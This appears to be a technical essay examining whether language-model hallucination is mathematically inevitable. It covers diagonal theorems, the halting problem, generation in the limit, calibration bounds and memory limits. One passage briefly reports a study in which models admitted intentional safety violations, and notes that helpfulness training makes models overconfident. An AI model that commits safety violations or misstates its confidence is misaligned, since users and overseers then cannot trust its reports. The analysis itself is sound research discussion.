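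*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, restates the point with the example of a man who hallucinates a dagger. His eyesight is normally reliable, so the hallucination is a breakdown in his perception of the world. The article argues that a chatbot's false statements involve no such breakdown, because the same process of producing humanlike text also produces its true statements.

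On this view, every output is bullshit, including "The Titanic sank in 1912", so bullshit is trivially inevitable. But the term then doesn't distinguish that answer from an invented citation.

A critic might object that Frankfurt's category of bullshit does not suit a system that is not an agent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that soft bullshit needs no agent, only a lack of concern for truth. That reply weakens their conclusion, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either. Its readings are still evidence about the temperature because they change with it.

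The better question is therefore whether a model's outputs and confidence depend on the evidence. To some extent they do. If a model's confidence had no connection with truth, the AUROC for predicting correctness from confidence would be 0.5, and the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed found values well above that. These figures do not refute Hicks, Humphries and Slater's claim that models are indifferent to truth, since they accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. But the figures show that a model can have better grounds for one claim than for another, and the fabrication predicate requires only that.

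Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the bullshit critique has implausible implications and that its broader aims are incoherent. He also presents evidence that this rhetoric undermines attempts in education to reduce the harm chatbots can do.

### Whether a model must fabricate

By definition, a model never fabricates if it estimates the support for each claim before making it and never expresses more confidence than the evidence warrants. This holds whatever the truth is. The diagonal construction can still make such a model wrong, but its guesses are still hedged and its careful inferences still have grounds. The inevitability theorem therefore fails for fabrication, even though every such model still makes errors on some truth function.

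This escape is more useful than always replying "I don't know". The model may answer questions outside its training data, and may do so without hedging if rules it has learned support the answer, as with 1 × 2 in Bowen Xu's example. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the model has made the same kind of mistake as the turkey.

The model must be able to track its grounds, and how hard that is depends on what counts as evidence. If a claim has grounds only when the training data state it, a program can search the data, which are finite. If a claim also has grounds when it follows logically from the data, no program can recognise every supported claim, because logical consequence is undecidable. But the predicate penalises only too much confidence. A program can search for a proof for a fixed time, assert the claim if it finds one and hedge if it does not. It will sometimes hedge a claim that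 it could have proved, but it will never fabricate. (This assumes that the data and the claims are in a formal language. Ordinary sentences are harder to handle.)

The inevitability result holds up better if hallucination means confident error than if it means fabrication, because confident error depends on whether the answer is true. A model can avoid confident error by always hedging or abstaining. But if it must answer at least one unseen question with confidence, the diagonal construction can make that answer false, however good the model's grounds were.

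Measuring confidence by consistency further strengthens the result. In the formal setting of Xu and colleagues, a model always gives the same output for the same input, so repeated questions never produce a contradiction and its confidence is always 1. If its wording matched this confidence, it would never hedge, and every wrong claim would be a confident error.

How well real models can track their grounds is an open question. Yona and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle, since the relevant information is inside the model, whereas the truth is not, but they describe several obstacles. Training examples that contain "I don't know" are fixed in advance, but the facts a model has stored change as it trains, so the examples can teach it to express doubt about facts it has stored or to assert ones it has not. Later training for helpfulness also tends to make a model overconfident.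 In one study they cite, models trained to confess their own misbehaviour learned to admit intentional safety violations but not hallucinations.

A model that hedges in the right places may still not be tracking its evidence. It could learn to express doubt whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of what it has stored about that name. Its wording would then match its evidence only by chance, as "14 March" matched the birthday.

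## Whether the real truth could be the function that the proof constructs

The theorems of Xu and colleagues are about truth functions that could exist, but users ask about the actual truth. Defenders of the formal model think its results carry over to it, and critics disagree. Much of the dispute comes from three claims that sound alike. Here, a truth function defeats a model if every training state of the model disagrees with the function on at least one input, so that the model hallucinates under Definition 4.

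| Name | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored truth | For each computable model h there is a computable truth function f that defeats h | Theorem 3 |
| Shared truth | For each set of models that a program can list, there is one computable f that defeats them all | Theorems 1 and 2 |
| Actual truth | The truth about the real world defeats every model | None of the three theorems |

Suppose that one weather forecaster always predicts rain, another snow and a third sun. Each is wrong on some days, and all three are wrong on foggy days. We can't infer from either fact whether today is foggy. A fourth forecaster who always predicts fog would be right on the foggy days, when the other three are wrong.

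Only the claim about the actual truth concerns the real world, and the other two do not imply it. Summaries of the theorems often blur this. Cossio reasons that Theorem 3 extends directly to practical applications because real models are among the total computable models. This shows that the theorem covers real models, but leaves open which truth function they are judged against. The 2025 paper *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* states that no computable model can perfectly reproduce "another arbitrary computable ground-truth function". This is correct if "arbitrary" means that no single training procedure succeeds on all such functions, but false if it means that, whichever such function we pick, no model will match it.

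### What a fixed truth cannot do

A computable truth function cannot differ from every computable model, because the program that calculates it is one of them. So if the actual truth is computable, an error-free program exists.

A defender can reply that the existence of the program doesn't help, because nobody knows which program it is and training has to find it. This fairly describes Theorem 3, which concerns a single training procedure, fixed in advance, that must succeed on every possible f. The theorem is trivial for a model that ignores its data, since such a model cannot match two different truths. It is interesting only for models that adapt, where it means that no computable way of adapting succeeds on every computable truth.

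Some versions of the proof claim more than this. Mohsin and colleagues list all computable language models, state that a program can produce the list, and then construct a computable f that differs from every model on it. But a computable f would be on any complete list of computable models, so it would have to differ from itself. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* contains the same slip. The theorem still holds in both papers if the list contains only some of the computable models, as it does for Xu and colleagues.

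The polynomial-time models matter because Xu and colleagues assume that all existing models belong to this set. A program can list them, so there is one f on which they all make errors. This f cannot be computable in polynomial time, because the model that calculates it would then be in the set and make no errors. To see how odd such an f can be, suppose that model number i may take up to mⁱ steps on an input of m characters. In the list of states described earlier, position 1,000 belongs to model 34 after ten training pairs, and the thousandth input has nine binary digits. Finding the correct answer for that input could take 9³⁴ steps, or about 3 × 10³², plus the time for training.

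The defenders do not need this artificial function, however. No polynomial-time model can decide Presburger arithmetic either, and nobody designed that theory to contradict a model. This argument is sound and concerns an actual subject but, as with the other hard problems described earlier, it does not establish how long a question must be before errors begin.

Every computable model does hallucinate under the single map of Suzuki and colleagues, but no program can choose an acceptable answer to every question on that map. Their construction orders the models by Gödel number, a whole number that encodes a program's text. The order is well defined, but no program can list the models in that order, because that would require deciding which programs halt on every input.

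This suggests an exact condition for the claim about the actual truth. I call a program a selector for an acceptable-output map if it halts on every input and returns an acceptable output.

- If the actual truth has a selector, the selector is a model that makes no errors.
- If it has no selector, every training state of every computable model errs somewhere. It also errs on infinitely many inputs, because if there were only finitely many errors, we could correct them with a table and obtain a selector.

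So every computable model hallucinates under the actual truth if and only if that truth has no selector. Having no selector is a stronger condition than being uncomputable. For instance, no program can recognise every faithful summary of a logical text, but a program that copies its source is a selector for faithful summaries.

### Which truths training can find

If the actual truth has a selector, could training find one? Xu and colleagues answer this in two appendix theorems for truths with one correct output per input.

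Theorem E3, the positive result described earlier, shows that for any set of total computable functions that a program can list, some model becomes error-free on each of them after finitely many examples, because it can answer with the first function on the list that fits every example so far. Since it never goes back to a function that an example has ruled out, it switches functions fewer times than the true function's position in the list. But if the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a truth whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long may come after about 10³⁰⁰ others. The model also cannot in general tell when it has found the true function, because a function further down the list may also fit every example so far but give a different answer on the next one.

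Theorem E2 is a limit on every model. Take any computable model h and collect all the truth functions on which h becomes error-free after finitely many examples. The theorem states that a program can list a set of total computable functions that includes all of these. The proof goes as follows:

1. A program lists every finite training set, meaning every finite table of questions and answers, whether the answers are right or not.
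2. For each table, it trains h on the table. It then defines a function that gives the table's answer to any question in the table and the trained model's answer to any other question.
3. Each of these functions is total and computable, because h always produces an answer. Together they form a list.
4. Suppose that h becomes error-free on some truth f after a certain finite set of examples. That set is one of the tables, and the trained model agrees with f everywhere, so the function defined from that table is f. Therefore f is on the list.

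Together, the two theorems imply that one model can become error-free on every truth in a class if and only if some program can list a set of total computable functions that includes the class. Theorem 3 follows because no program can list all the total computable functions. For any model, the list in Theorem E2 therefore omits some computable truth, and the model never becomes error-free on that truth.

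Very large classes meet this condition. For example, a program can list every function computable within a given time limit, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps for an input of length n, by running each candidate with a clock and printing a default answer when time runs out. This works for any computable limit, and stating a limit requires much less knowledge than stating the answers. If somebody could show that the real answers can always be worked out within a stated computable limit, one model could in principle learn the real truth, assuming one right answer per question.

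Suzuki and colleagues instead say that the core of the diagonal arguments is that the set of possible truths is uncountable, meaning that its members cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This does not fit Theorem 3, where every possible truth is computable. Each has a program, and programs can be numbered because they are finite texts. The difficulty there is that no program produces the numbered list.

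If the training procedure did not have to be computable, it could follow the numbering, use the first function that fits the examples, and learn every computable truth. Each trained state would still be an ordinary computable model. Suzuki and colleagues do not require training procedures to be computable, and they rely on this when they remark that learning is possible if the truth belongs to some countable set. Theorem 3 therefore limits what computable training can find, but it does not rule out a computable model that matches the truth.

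### Truths that no program calculates

This assumes that the real truth is computable, and Suzuki and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that. The standard example of an uncomputable function is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops. For every program there is a correct answer, but Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can give the correct answer in every case. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) uses the halting problem to distinguish functions that exist as mathematical objects from functions that a step-by-step procedure can calculate.

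Arithmetic is the other standard case. Its sentences are about whole numbers and use addition and multiplication, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". We can translate the statement that a given program stops into a sentence of this kind. A program that recognised all true sentences of arithmetic would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetical truth is harder still, because no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, whereas a formula can pick out the programs that stop.

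Mathematical subjects differ greatly in this respect, and not in the way one might expect.

| Questions | Can one program answer them all correctly? | What a program that is never wrong can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers with addition and order (Presburger arithmetic) | Yes | Answer every question |
| Real numbers with addition, multiplication and order | Yes, as Tarski showed | Answer every question |
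| Whether a given program stops | No | Confirm some that stop by running them, prove that some others never stop, and decline the rest |
| Whole numbers with addition and multiplication | No | Assert what it can prove from true axioms, and decline the rest |

As Imamura notes, we cannot infer from the existence of a perfect program for the first two subjects whether a deployed language model will answer correctly.

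For the last two subjects, the claim about the actual truth is correct if a model must answer "yes" or "no" to every question. Mohsin and colleagues prove it for halting. Suppose a model were wrong about only finitely many programs. Then a table of the right answers for those programs, combined with the model, would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So every model is wrong about infinitely many programs. The truth in this argument does not depend on the model, so the argument is much better evidence for the defenders than Theorem 3, and it does not need that theorem.

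Mohsin and colleagues add that these are not contrived examples, because users naturally ask questions such as "Will this loop terminate?" People do ask this, but the theorem is about all programs, and a model that errs on infinitely many of them might be right about every program that anyone ever submits. Most loops that programmers ask about were written to stop, and often a short argument shows whether they do. Nobody has shown that the programs people care about are as hard to decide as programs in general.

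The conclusion also depends on forbidding cautious answers. Mohsin and colleagues describe a dilemma in which refusing to answer reveals incompleteness and attempting an answer leads to hallucination. But an incomplete answer can still be true. For example, a model could run the program for a million steps and then report either that it stopped or that it had not stopped yet. If such reports are acceptable outputs, the halting question has a selector, even though no program solves the halting problem. Imamura's results restore an impossibility by requiring definite answers on certain questions, as described earlier.

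Outside help changes this only in part. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* describes an "absolute escape" for a model that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the correct answer in one step. A model that repeats the oracle's answers makes no mistakes on the questions the oracle covers. But Imamura proves his limit on coverage for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. An ordinary database is not an oracle for halting, and even a system that had one would face the same limit at the next level, for example on questions about whether a program halts on every possible input.

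Chance might make the truth about the physical world uncomputable too. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and question n is how toss n landed. Each program has probability zero of matching the whole infinite sequence. Since there are only countably many programs, the probability that at least one of them matches it is also zero. Almost certainly, then, no computable model would answer every question correctly. But the argument needs infinitely many tosses, and people will only ever ask about a finite number.

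### Truths that depend on one another

The diagonal proof sets the answer to each question freely, but real answers constrain one another. Take the questions "Did the Titanic sink in 1912?" and "Did the Titanic sink before 1913?" If the proof uses both to contradict models, it may set the first answer to "yes" and the second to "no". The meanings of the words make it impossible for both answers to be correct. Logic and physical law impose similar constraints. For example, the positions and velocities of the planets today almost completely determine where they will be tomorrow.

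If only truth functions that describe a possible world count, Theorem 3 does not automatically apply, since the f it supplies for a model may not describe one. A defender can answer that constraints reduce the proof's freedom without removing it. Xu and colleagues' theorem about orderings, described earlier, is an example. The truth in that theorem must be consistent, so if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. After 50 stages, the model has seen how 100 strings compare. These strings form 4,950 pairs, and the order of the 99 neighbouring pairs determines the rest. But nothing determines the order of the next two strings, so the construction can place both above all the earlier ones in whichever order it needs.

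A further theorem in the same appendix asks about the ordering as a whole. The ordering is either like the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which have a first member, or like the integers, which extend without end in both directions. After each batch of comparisons, the model has to say which it is. If the model says that there is a first member, the construction puts a new string below all the others. If the model says that there is none, the construction adds new strings only at the top. Consider the two ways this can go:

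- If the model says "first member" infinitely often, the ordering keeps gaining new lowest strings and never has a first member, so the model was wrong each of those times.
- If the model says it only finitely often, the construction eventually stops adding strings at the bottom. The ordering then has a first member, and the model is wrong from that point on.

Either way, the model gives infinitely many wrong answers, although the ordering is always consistent. The proof needs only the condition found earlier, that infinitely many answers stay open, and not complete freedom in choosing them.

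Xu and colleagues give rankings of films and songs, the dates of events and the alphabetical order of words as examples of what their orderings represent. Alphabetical order is a poor example, because a short program can put any two words in order without error, while the theorem is about a model that must handle every computable ordering, including ones constructed to contradict it. Dates are a better example, since past events do not settle the order of future ones. But unlike the constructed orderings, the order in which two events happen does not depend on what a model has predicted, except perhaps when people act on the prediction.

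### Questions of limited length

Bowen Xu objects that real inputs are finite in length. This is not enough by itself, because the formal setting already contains only finite strings, and there are infinitely many of them. The objection works if inputs also have a maximum length, as they do for real models, which have a limited context window. A program can then store one right answer to each question in a table, so every truth has a selector.

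This holds even for uncomputable subjects. For example, a complete table of which programs of up to 1,000 bits stop exists, because each program either stops or doesn't, although nobody knows how to fill it in. The table can even be compressed into a number of 1,001 bits that records how many of the programs stop, since there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them. Anyone who had this number could run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, and would then know the others never will. But no program can compute the corresponding number for every length limit, because it would then solve the halting problem.

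The usual reply is that a complete table of questions and answers is physically impossible. With 26 letters and a space, there are more strings of 56 characters than atoms in the observable universe, estimated at about 10⁸⁰. Many ordinary questions are longer than 56 characters. Bowen Xu similarly accepts that no system in an open world can collect and memorise all facts.

This reply is correct about tables, but it changes the original claim. The diagonal proof's claim is that no program of any size can succeed on every truth. The reply's claim is that no program of a realistic size can store the answers, which is true only if the answers have no pattern that a smaller program could use. For example, a few lines of code can add any two 50-digit numbers, although a table of all such sums would be impossible to build. Also, most strings of 56 characters are gibberish, and "this is not a question"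 is an acceptable answer to nearly all of them.

Mohsin and colleagues have an argument that does work for questions of limited length, which compares the number of truth functions with the number of programs of a given size. For example, a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so for a fixed design there are at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) such models. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ strings of up to ten characters ("is it hot" has nine) in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If each string is a yes-or-no question, there are 2^(2.1 × 10¹⁴) possible sets of answers. Models of this design and size can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of them.

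Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable on functions that cannot be compressed. They are right, but this is again a claim about most possible truth functions, not the real one. Almost all the functions they count give random answers to strings such as "qzv kkw". Their argument applies to the real world only to the extent that real answers are as patternless as random ones. Some are, such as strangers' birthdays, and the next section covers theorems about such facts.

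*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* uses a related argument about a single long answer. It adds to the truth function one question whose answer is a random string too long for the model to store. A real counterpart would be a request to recite a passage from a novel word for word, and a given model may be too small to store all such texts. But the proof fixes the model's size before choosing the string, and a larger model could store that string.

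### What would settle the matter

The defenders could settle the question in their favor by describing a natural class of questions, of a kind that people really ask, and proving that it is rich enough for an impossibility proof. The proof could show that the actual answers have no selector, as with halting, or that the possible truths always leave some further question open whatever examples a model has seen, as with orderings. The second result would still be about what training can guarantee, and someone would have to explain why the actual truth is one of those that defeat the model. Either proof must also specify which cautious answers are acceptable.

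The critics would need to show that the real truth about some subject belongs to a class that a program can list. Theorem E3 would then supply a model that eventually makes no mistakes about that subject. To matter in practice, the proof would also need a realistic number of examples and running time, which Theorem E3 does not provide. Suzuki and colleagues add that such a proof would have to assume something about natural language, and that suitable assumptions are hard to find.

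Xu and colleagues leave this as an open problem. They ask which real-world problems language models can provably handle without hallucinating, and divide the question into what models can compute, how complex real problems are, and how models could reach their theoretical limits.

The defenders have the easier task, because if even one subject has no selector, the truth as a whole has none. So if the halting question is part of the real world and a model must answer "yes" or "no", the defenders are right about the truth as a whole. The critics could be right only about individual subjects, and would have to argue for each one separately. But results about single subjects are also more useful, since a user who asks about train times gains nothing from knowing that the same model must fail on some programs.

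Much of this work is done for formal subjects. Addition and Presburger arithmetic have selectors, and halting has none if a model must always give a definite answer. For history, medicine or law, nobody has written down which truth functions are possible, and until someone does, we can't prove either that a selector exists or that none does.

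## Impossibility results built on other definitions of truth

The theorems described so far compare a reply with the right answer, or a set of right answers, to a particular question. Other results define truth as a set of valid statements, and a model hallucinates if it produces a statement outside that set. In the simplest versions, the model isn't given a question, so it can produce statements on any subject. A model with information about Rome but none about Paris can avoid mistakes by producing only statements about Rome.

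With this freedom, a model can produce error-free output under very general conditions. Errors become unavoidable again only if the model must also meet another requirement, such as covering every valid statement, imitating the frequencies in its training text or working with little memory.

### Valid output in the long run

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game that starts with a list of candidate languages, each a set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and shows a generator its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string of K eventually appears. After each example, the generator must output a string it has not yet seen. It sees only valid examples and is never told whether its own outputs are valid. An output outside K is equivalent to a hallucination. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection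 in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the languages must be infinite for the problem to be interesting, because the generator would run out of new strings in a finite one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list of languages, there is a generator that eventually produces only correct strings. Whichever language K the adversary picks from the list, and in whatever order it shows the examples, there is a step t* after which every output belongs to K. For finite lists, according to Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that a different algorithm is always right once it has seen a number of distinct strings that depends only on the list.

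Suppose the list is L₁ (all whole numbers), L₂ (multiples of 3), L₃ (even numbers) and L₄ (multiples of 4), and the truth is L₃. The generator could use the first language that fits the examples, as the learner in Theorem E3 of Xu and colleagues does with functions. That works for functions, but it fails here because every even number is a whole number, so no example ever rules out L₁. The generator might therefore output 7, which is not in L₃, at any time.

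Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, outlined in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), avoids this by building a chain of languages. A language on the list joins the chain if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier language that also fits. After n examples, the generator considers at most the first n languages on the list and outputs a new string from the last language in the chain.

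| Examples so far | Languages that fit | Chain | A possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 24, 36, 48 | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ | L₁, L₂ | 15 (wrong) |
| The same and 8 | L₁, L₃, L₄ | L₁, L₃, L₄ | 16 (right) |
| The same and 2 | L₁, L₃ | L₁, L₃ | 10 (right) |

Any earlier language that lacks a string of K is ruled out when that string appears. The remaining earlier languages all contain K, so K enters the chain and stays there. Every later language in the chain is a subset of K, so its strings are valid too.

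### Why the answer changes

In the second row of the table, the generator is right although it is using the wrong language, because it only needs some true statements, not the full set. Identifying the true language is much harder. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can do this from examples for some simple families of languages, such as those that finite automata produce (*Generation through the lens of learning theory*, 2024). A model that has to reproduce a ground-truth function f must answer every question, so it cannot restrict its output to a safe subset of the truth.

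But the list of candidate truths matters as much as the freedom to choose a subject. Suppose the adversary can use any infinite set of strings as the truth. It declares each string the generator outputs invalid, then shows as its next example the earliest string it has neither shown nor declared invalid. The strings it shows form an infinite set that contains none of the generator's outputs. If the generator is a program, another program can decide which strings are in the set, because the adversary goes through the strings in order. So for each computable generator there is a computable truth on which it is always wrong, as in Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues.

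This is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which covers the computable sets because there are countably many of them. Their generator has to check which strings belong to each candidate set, and no program can do this for all the computable sets. If one could, the generator would be a program and the adversary could defeat it.

For a list that a program can write out, a model that sees questions with their answers can learn the whole truth, by Theorem E3. If the examples include only true statements, learning the whole truth can be impossible, but the model can still say something true.

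### The trade-off with breadth

In the second row of the table, the generator outputs only multiples of 4 and so leaves out half of the even numbers. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe this as a trade-off between validity and breadth, and note that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether it is necessary. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that it is necessary for a large family of language models. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as saying that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output, a failure known as mode collapse.

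A small example shows why. Suppose that "n is a whole number" is valid for every n, and that "the club has a member number n" is valid up to the size of the club. The club may have any finite number of members, or its numbers may go on forever. A generator that talks only about whole numbers never makes a mistake. Now suppose that it must eventually cover all the valid statements and no others. The adversary can proceed as follows:

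1. It shows statements that are true of a club with one member until the generator covers exactly those. The generator has to reach this point, because the club may really have one member.
2. It reveals member 2 and continues until the generator covers exactly the statements for a club with two members.
3. It goes on in this way, adding one member at a time.

If the generator gets stuck at some stage, it fails for a club of that size. If it never gets stuck, every member number eventually appears and the club is unlimited, but the generator has settled on a finite club infinitely often, leaving out valid statements each time.

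A narrow model can avoid false statements, so the theorem does not imply that every model must make them. But staying narrow is easier for a model that chooses its own subjects than for a chatbot, which must either make a claim or decline when a user asks about member 300.

### Calibration and facts that appear once

While Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove that a trade-off exists, Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often a language model makes false statements. They treat the model as a probability distribution over documents, without prompts, where each document makes at most one claim of the kind they study. A claim is a fact if the source of the training text has any chance of stating it, and otherwise a hallucination. The training documents are independent samples from this source and contain no errors.

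The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. They contrast such facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from rules.

The model also has to be calibrated. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the claims it generates with probability z have, on average, probability z in the source. This differs from the calibration of confidence scores described earlier. A calibrated model is not necessarily good, since a model that generates every possible claim equally often is perfectly calibrated.

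The rate depends on how much of the truth is missing from the training data. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate this. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 40 of them belong to species that appear only once in the records, then the next bird has about a 40% chance of belonging to a new species. Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to facts. Let MF be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents n. With probability at least 99%,

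hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

Suppose a model trains on a million posts about people's lunches, and 400,000 of the lunches appear only once, so MF is 0.4. Suppose also that its miscalibration is 0.02 and there are a million plausible false claims for every true one. The bound is then 0.4 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.373, so at least 37% of the lunches the model describes never happened.

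The reason is that about 40% of the lunches in new posts from the source will be missing from the training data, so a calibrated model must also describe missing lunches about 40% of the time. The training data doesn't show which missing lunches happened, and the false ones outnumber the true ones by a million to one, so almost all of the model's descriptions of missing lunches are false.

This argument assumes regularity, meaning that the training data make no missing claim more likely than another. Many real facts violate this assumption. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version for worlds that are only roughly regular, but its bound weakens as people become more predictable.

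The bound is close to the best possible for calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm, useless as a language model, that outputs a random missing claim with probability MF and otherwise a random fact from its training data. With high probability it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most MF.

They don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, and the bound leaves out several important cases:

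- Facts that appear more than once. Most publications appear in several places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages, so the bound does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.
- Systematic facts, such as the results of calculations.
- Summaries and other tasks with a source, where a program could in principle compare the output with the source and remove mistakes.
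- Models after further training. Training with human feedback, for instance, reduced GPT-4's hallucinations but made its confidence on a multiple-choice exam less well calibrated.

Unlike the diagonal proofs, the argument uses only a finite set of claims, so a maximum length for questions, which defeats the diagonal construction, does not affect it. The argument also holds whether or not a program can compute the truth, because the model lacks information that no amount of computing can supply.

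### Generating and recognising valid statements

Kalai and colleagues extend this work to prompts, abstention and facts that are not arbitrary. They divide the plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model generates a member of E. As before, the training data contain no errors.

They compare generating text with a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings are valid ones from the training source, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a string as valid when the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv be the share of wrong answers on the test, and let A be the set of strings that the model counts as valid. Then

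err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the source give to A. The proof is short:

1. Half of the test strings come from each group, so 2 × err_iiv is the source's probability for strings outside A plus the share of all errors that are in A.
2. The model gives each error in A a probability greater than 1/|E|. The share of errors in A is therefore no more than the probability that the model generates one of them.
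3. The source's probability for strings outside A is within δ of the model's. In the model, valid strings outside A contribute at most |V|/|E| to this probability, and errors contribute the rest.
4. Adding these together, 2 × err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

If the training data reveal no pattern in the valid strings, the test does little better than chance and err_iiv is close to one half. If errors also greatly outnumber valid strings and δ is small, the model generates errors most of the time.

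With prompts, the bound for arbitrary facts resembles the one from Kalai and Vempala. Suppose that each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and that "I don't know" is also valid. Let sr be the share of the N training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. If every question has at least m wrong answers, then with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

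For birthdays, m is 364. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is only approximately true, and only for large N. With δ = 0, the formula gives about 18% for a hundred million examples but less than 8% for a million.

The bound applies to base models, which have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the text it sees. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the strings in A up or down would improve the match, so pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that always says "I don't know" never errs, but its δ is large. If the training examples answer 90% of questions, the model abstains 100% of the time and the source only 10%, so δ is 0.9 and the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

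Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem shows that a trade-off is unavoidable, since a model that makes no errors must fail to match its training text.

The comparison with classification also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing only between "her mind" and "his mind". The last two words are the same in both prompts, so the model must make errors at least half the time. A model that can use the whole sentence can avoid these errors. Decryption is another example, because a model may be asked questions of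 the form "What is the decryption of c?" that no efficient program can answer, though "I don't know" is a valid reply.

### Saying anything new

If a calibrated model has to make errors, one might hope that a badly calibrated model could avoid them. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not enough in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability at all to statements that are missing from its training data. Let U be the set of missing statements. The theorem makes two assumptions:

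- Sparsity: at most K statements are true, and K is small compared with the number of possible statements.
- Regular facts: given the training data, all statements in U are equally likely to be true.

If the model innovates, the probability that it gives some weight to a false statement is at least 1 − K/|U|, taken over the possible worlds that fit the training data. For the proof, take any missing statement that the model might generate, and let q be the probability that it is true. Every missing statement has the same q, so the expected number of true ones among all |U| of them is q|U|. That number can't exceed K, the total number of true statements, so q is at most K/|U|. With a million true statements and a trillion missing ones, the chance that the model never says anything false is at most one in a million.

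On its own, this is a weak conclusion. As Kalai and Vempala point out, most language models give every string some probability, so they all hallucinate with some probability, and what matters is how often. Das and Srivastava also prove a bound on the rate. If g(U) is the probability that the model says something new, then with probability at least 1 − d,

hallucination rate ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(d|U|)).

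With the same numbers and d = 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. This bound doesn't depend on calibration or on the amount of training data. The model can avoid errors completely only by repeating the training data.

This result seems to conflict with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, in which a generator produces something new at every step and eventually makes no errors. The difference comes from the assumption of regular facts. In the game with numbers, the examples eventually make an even number a much safer choice than an odd one. Under regular facts, no new statement is ever safer than another, so the generator can't avoid errors by choosing safer statements.

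The assumption is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for language in general. Das and Srivastava suggest that the set of statements could be all the word sequences that fit in a model's context window. That set would include new sums, such as 48,213 + 5 = 48,218, and rewordings of training sentences. Under the assumption, a correct new sum would be no more likely to be true than an incorrect one, but a model that can add is a counterexample.

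Their experiments are small. In one, they trained n-gram models, which predict each word from a few previous ones, on made-up personal records. Every new record the models produced was false, which the authors say was expected because the records have no structure. In the other, they trained similar models on 2,350 short customer reviews, and the rate of hallucination closely followed the rate of new output. But a person and four language models judged hallucination by whether the output could be a review, not by whether its claims were true.

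### Limited memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every fact. The facts are a random selection from a large set of plausible claims, so the model can learn them only by memorising. All other claims count as false. The model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact, and it may decline to answer. A hallucination is a false claim with a high score.

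The problem resembles that of a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that records which items belong to a set. It uses little memory but sometimes reports that an item is in the set when it is not. Guo and Li prove a lower limit on the memory that any such system needs. Suppose that a model accepts or rejects each claim, wrongly rejects a share a of the facts and wrongly accepts a share b of the false claims. When facts are very rare among the plausible claims, it needs at least

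(1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/b) + a log₂(a/(1 − b))

bits of memory per fact. If the model forgets nothing, this is log₂(1/b). With 10 bits per fact, it then has to accept at least one false claim in 1,024. If there are a million facts and a trillion plausible claims, that makes nearly a billion false claims, about a thousand for every fact. With the same memory, a model that forgets one fact in ten can reduce the share to about one in 3,200.

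Guo and Li show that if a model uses its memory as efficiently as possible and is trained with the usual logarithmic loss, it gives all the facts the same high score. It also gives exactly that score to a share q of the false claims, and 0 to the rest. A stricter threshold therefore cannot remove these false claims without also rejecting the facts. The memory per fact is log₂(1/q) bits.

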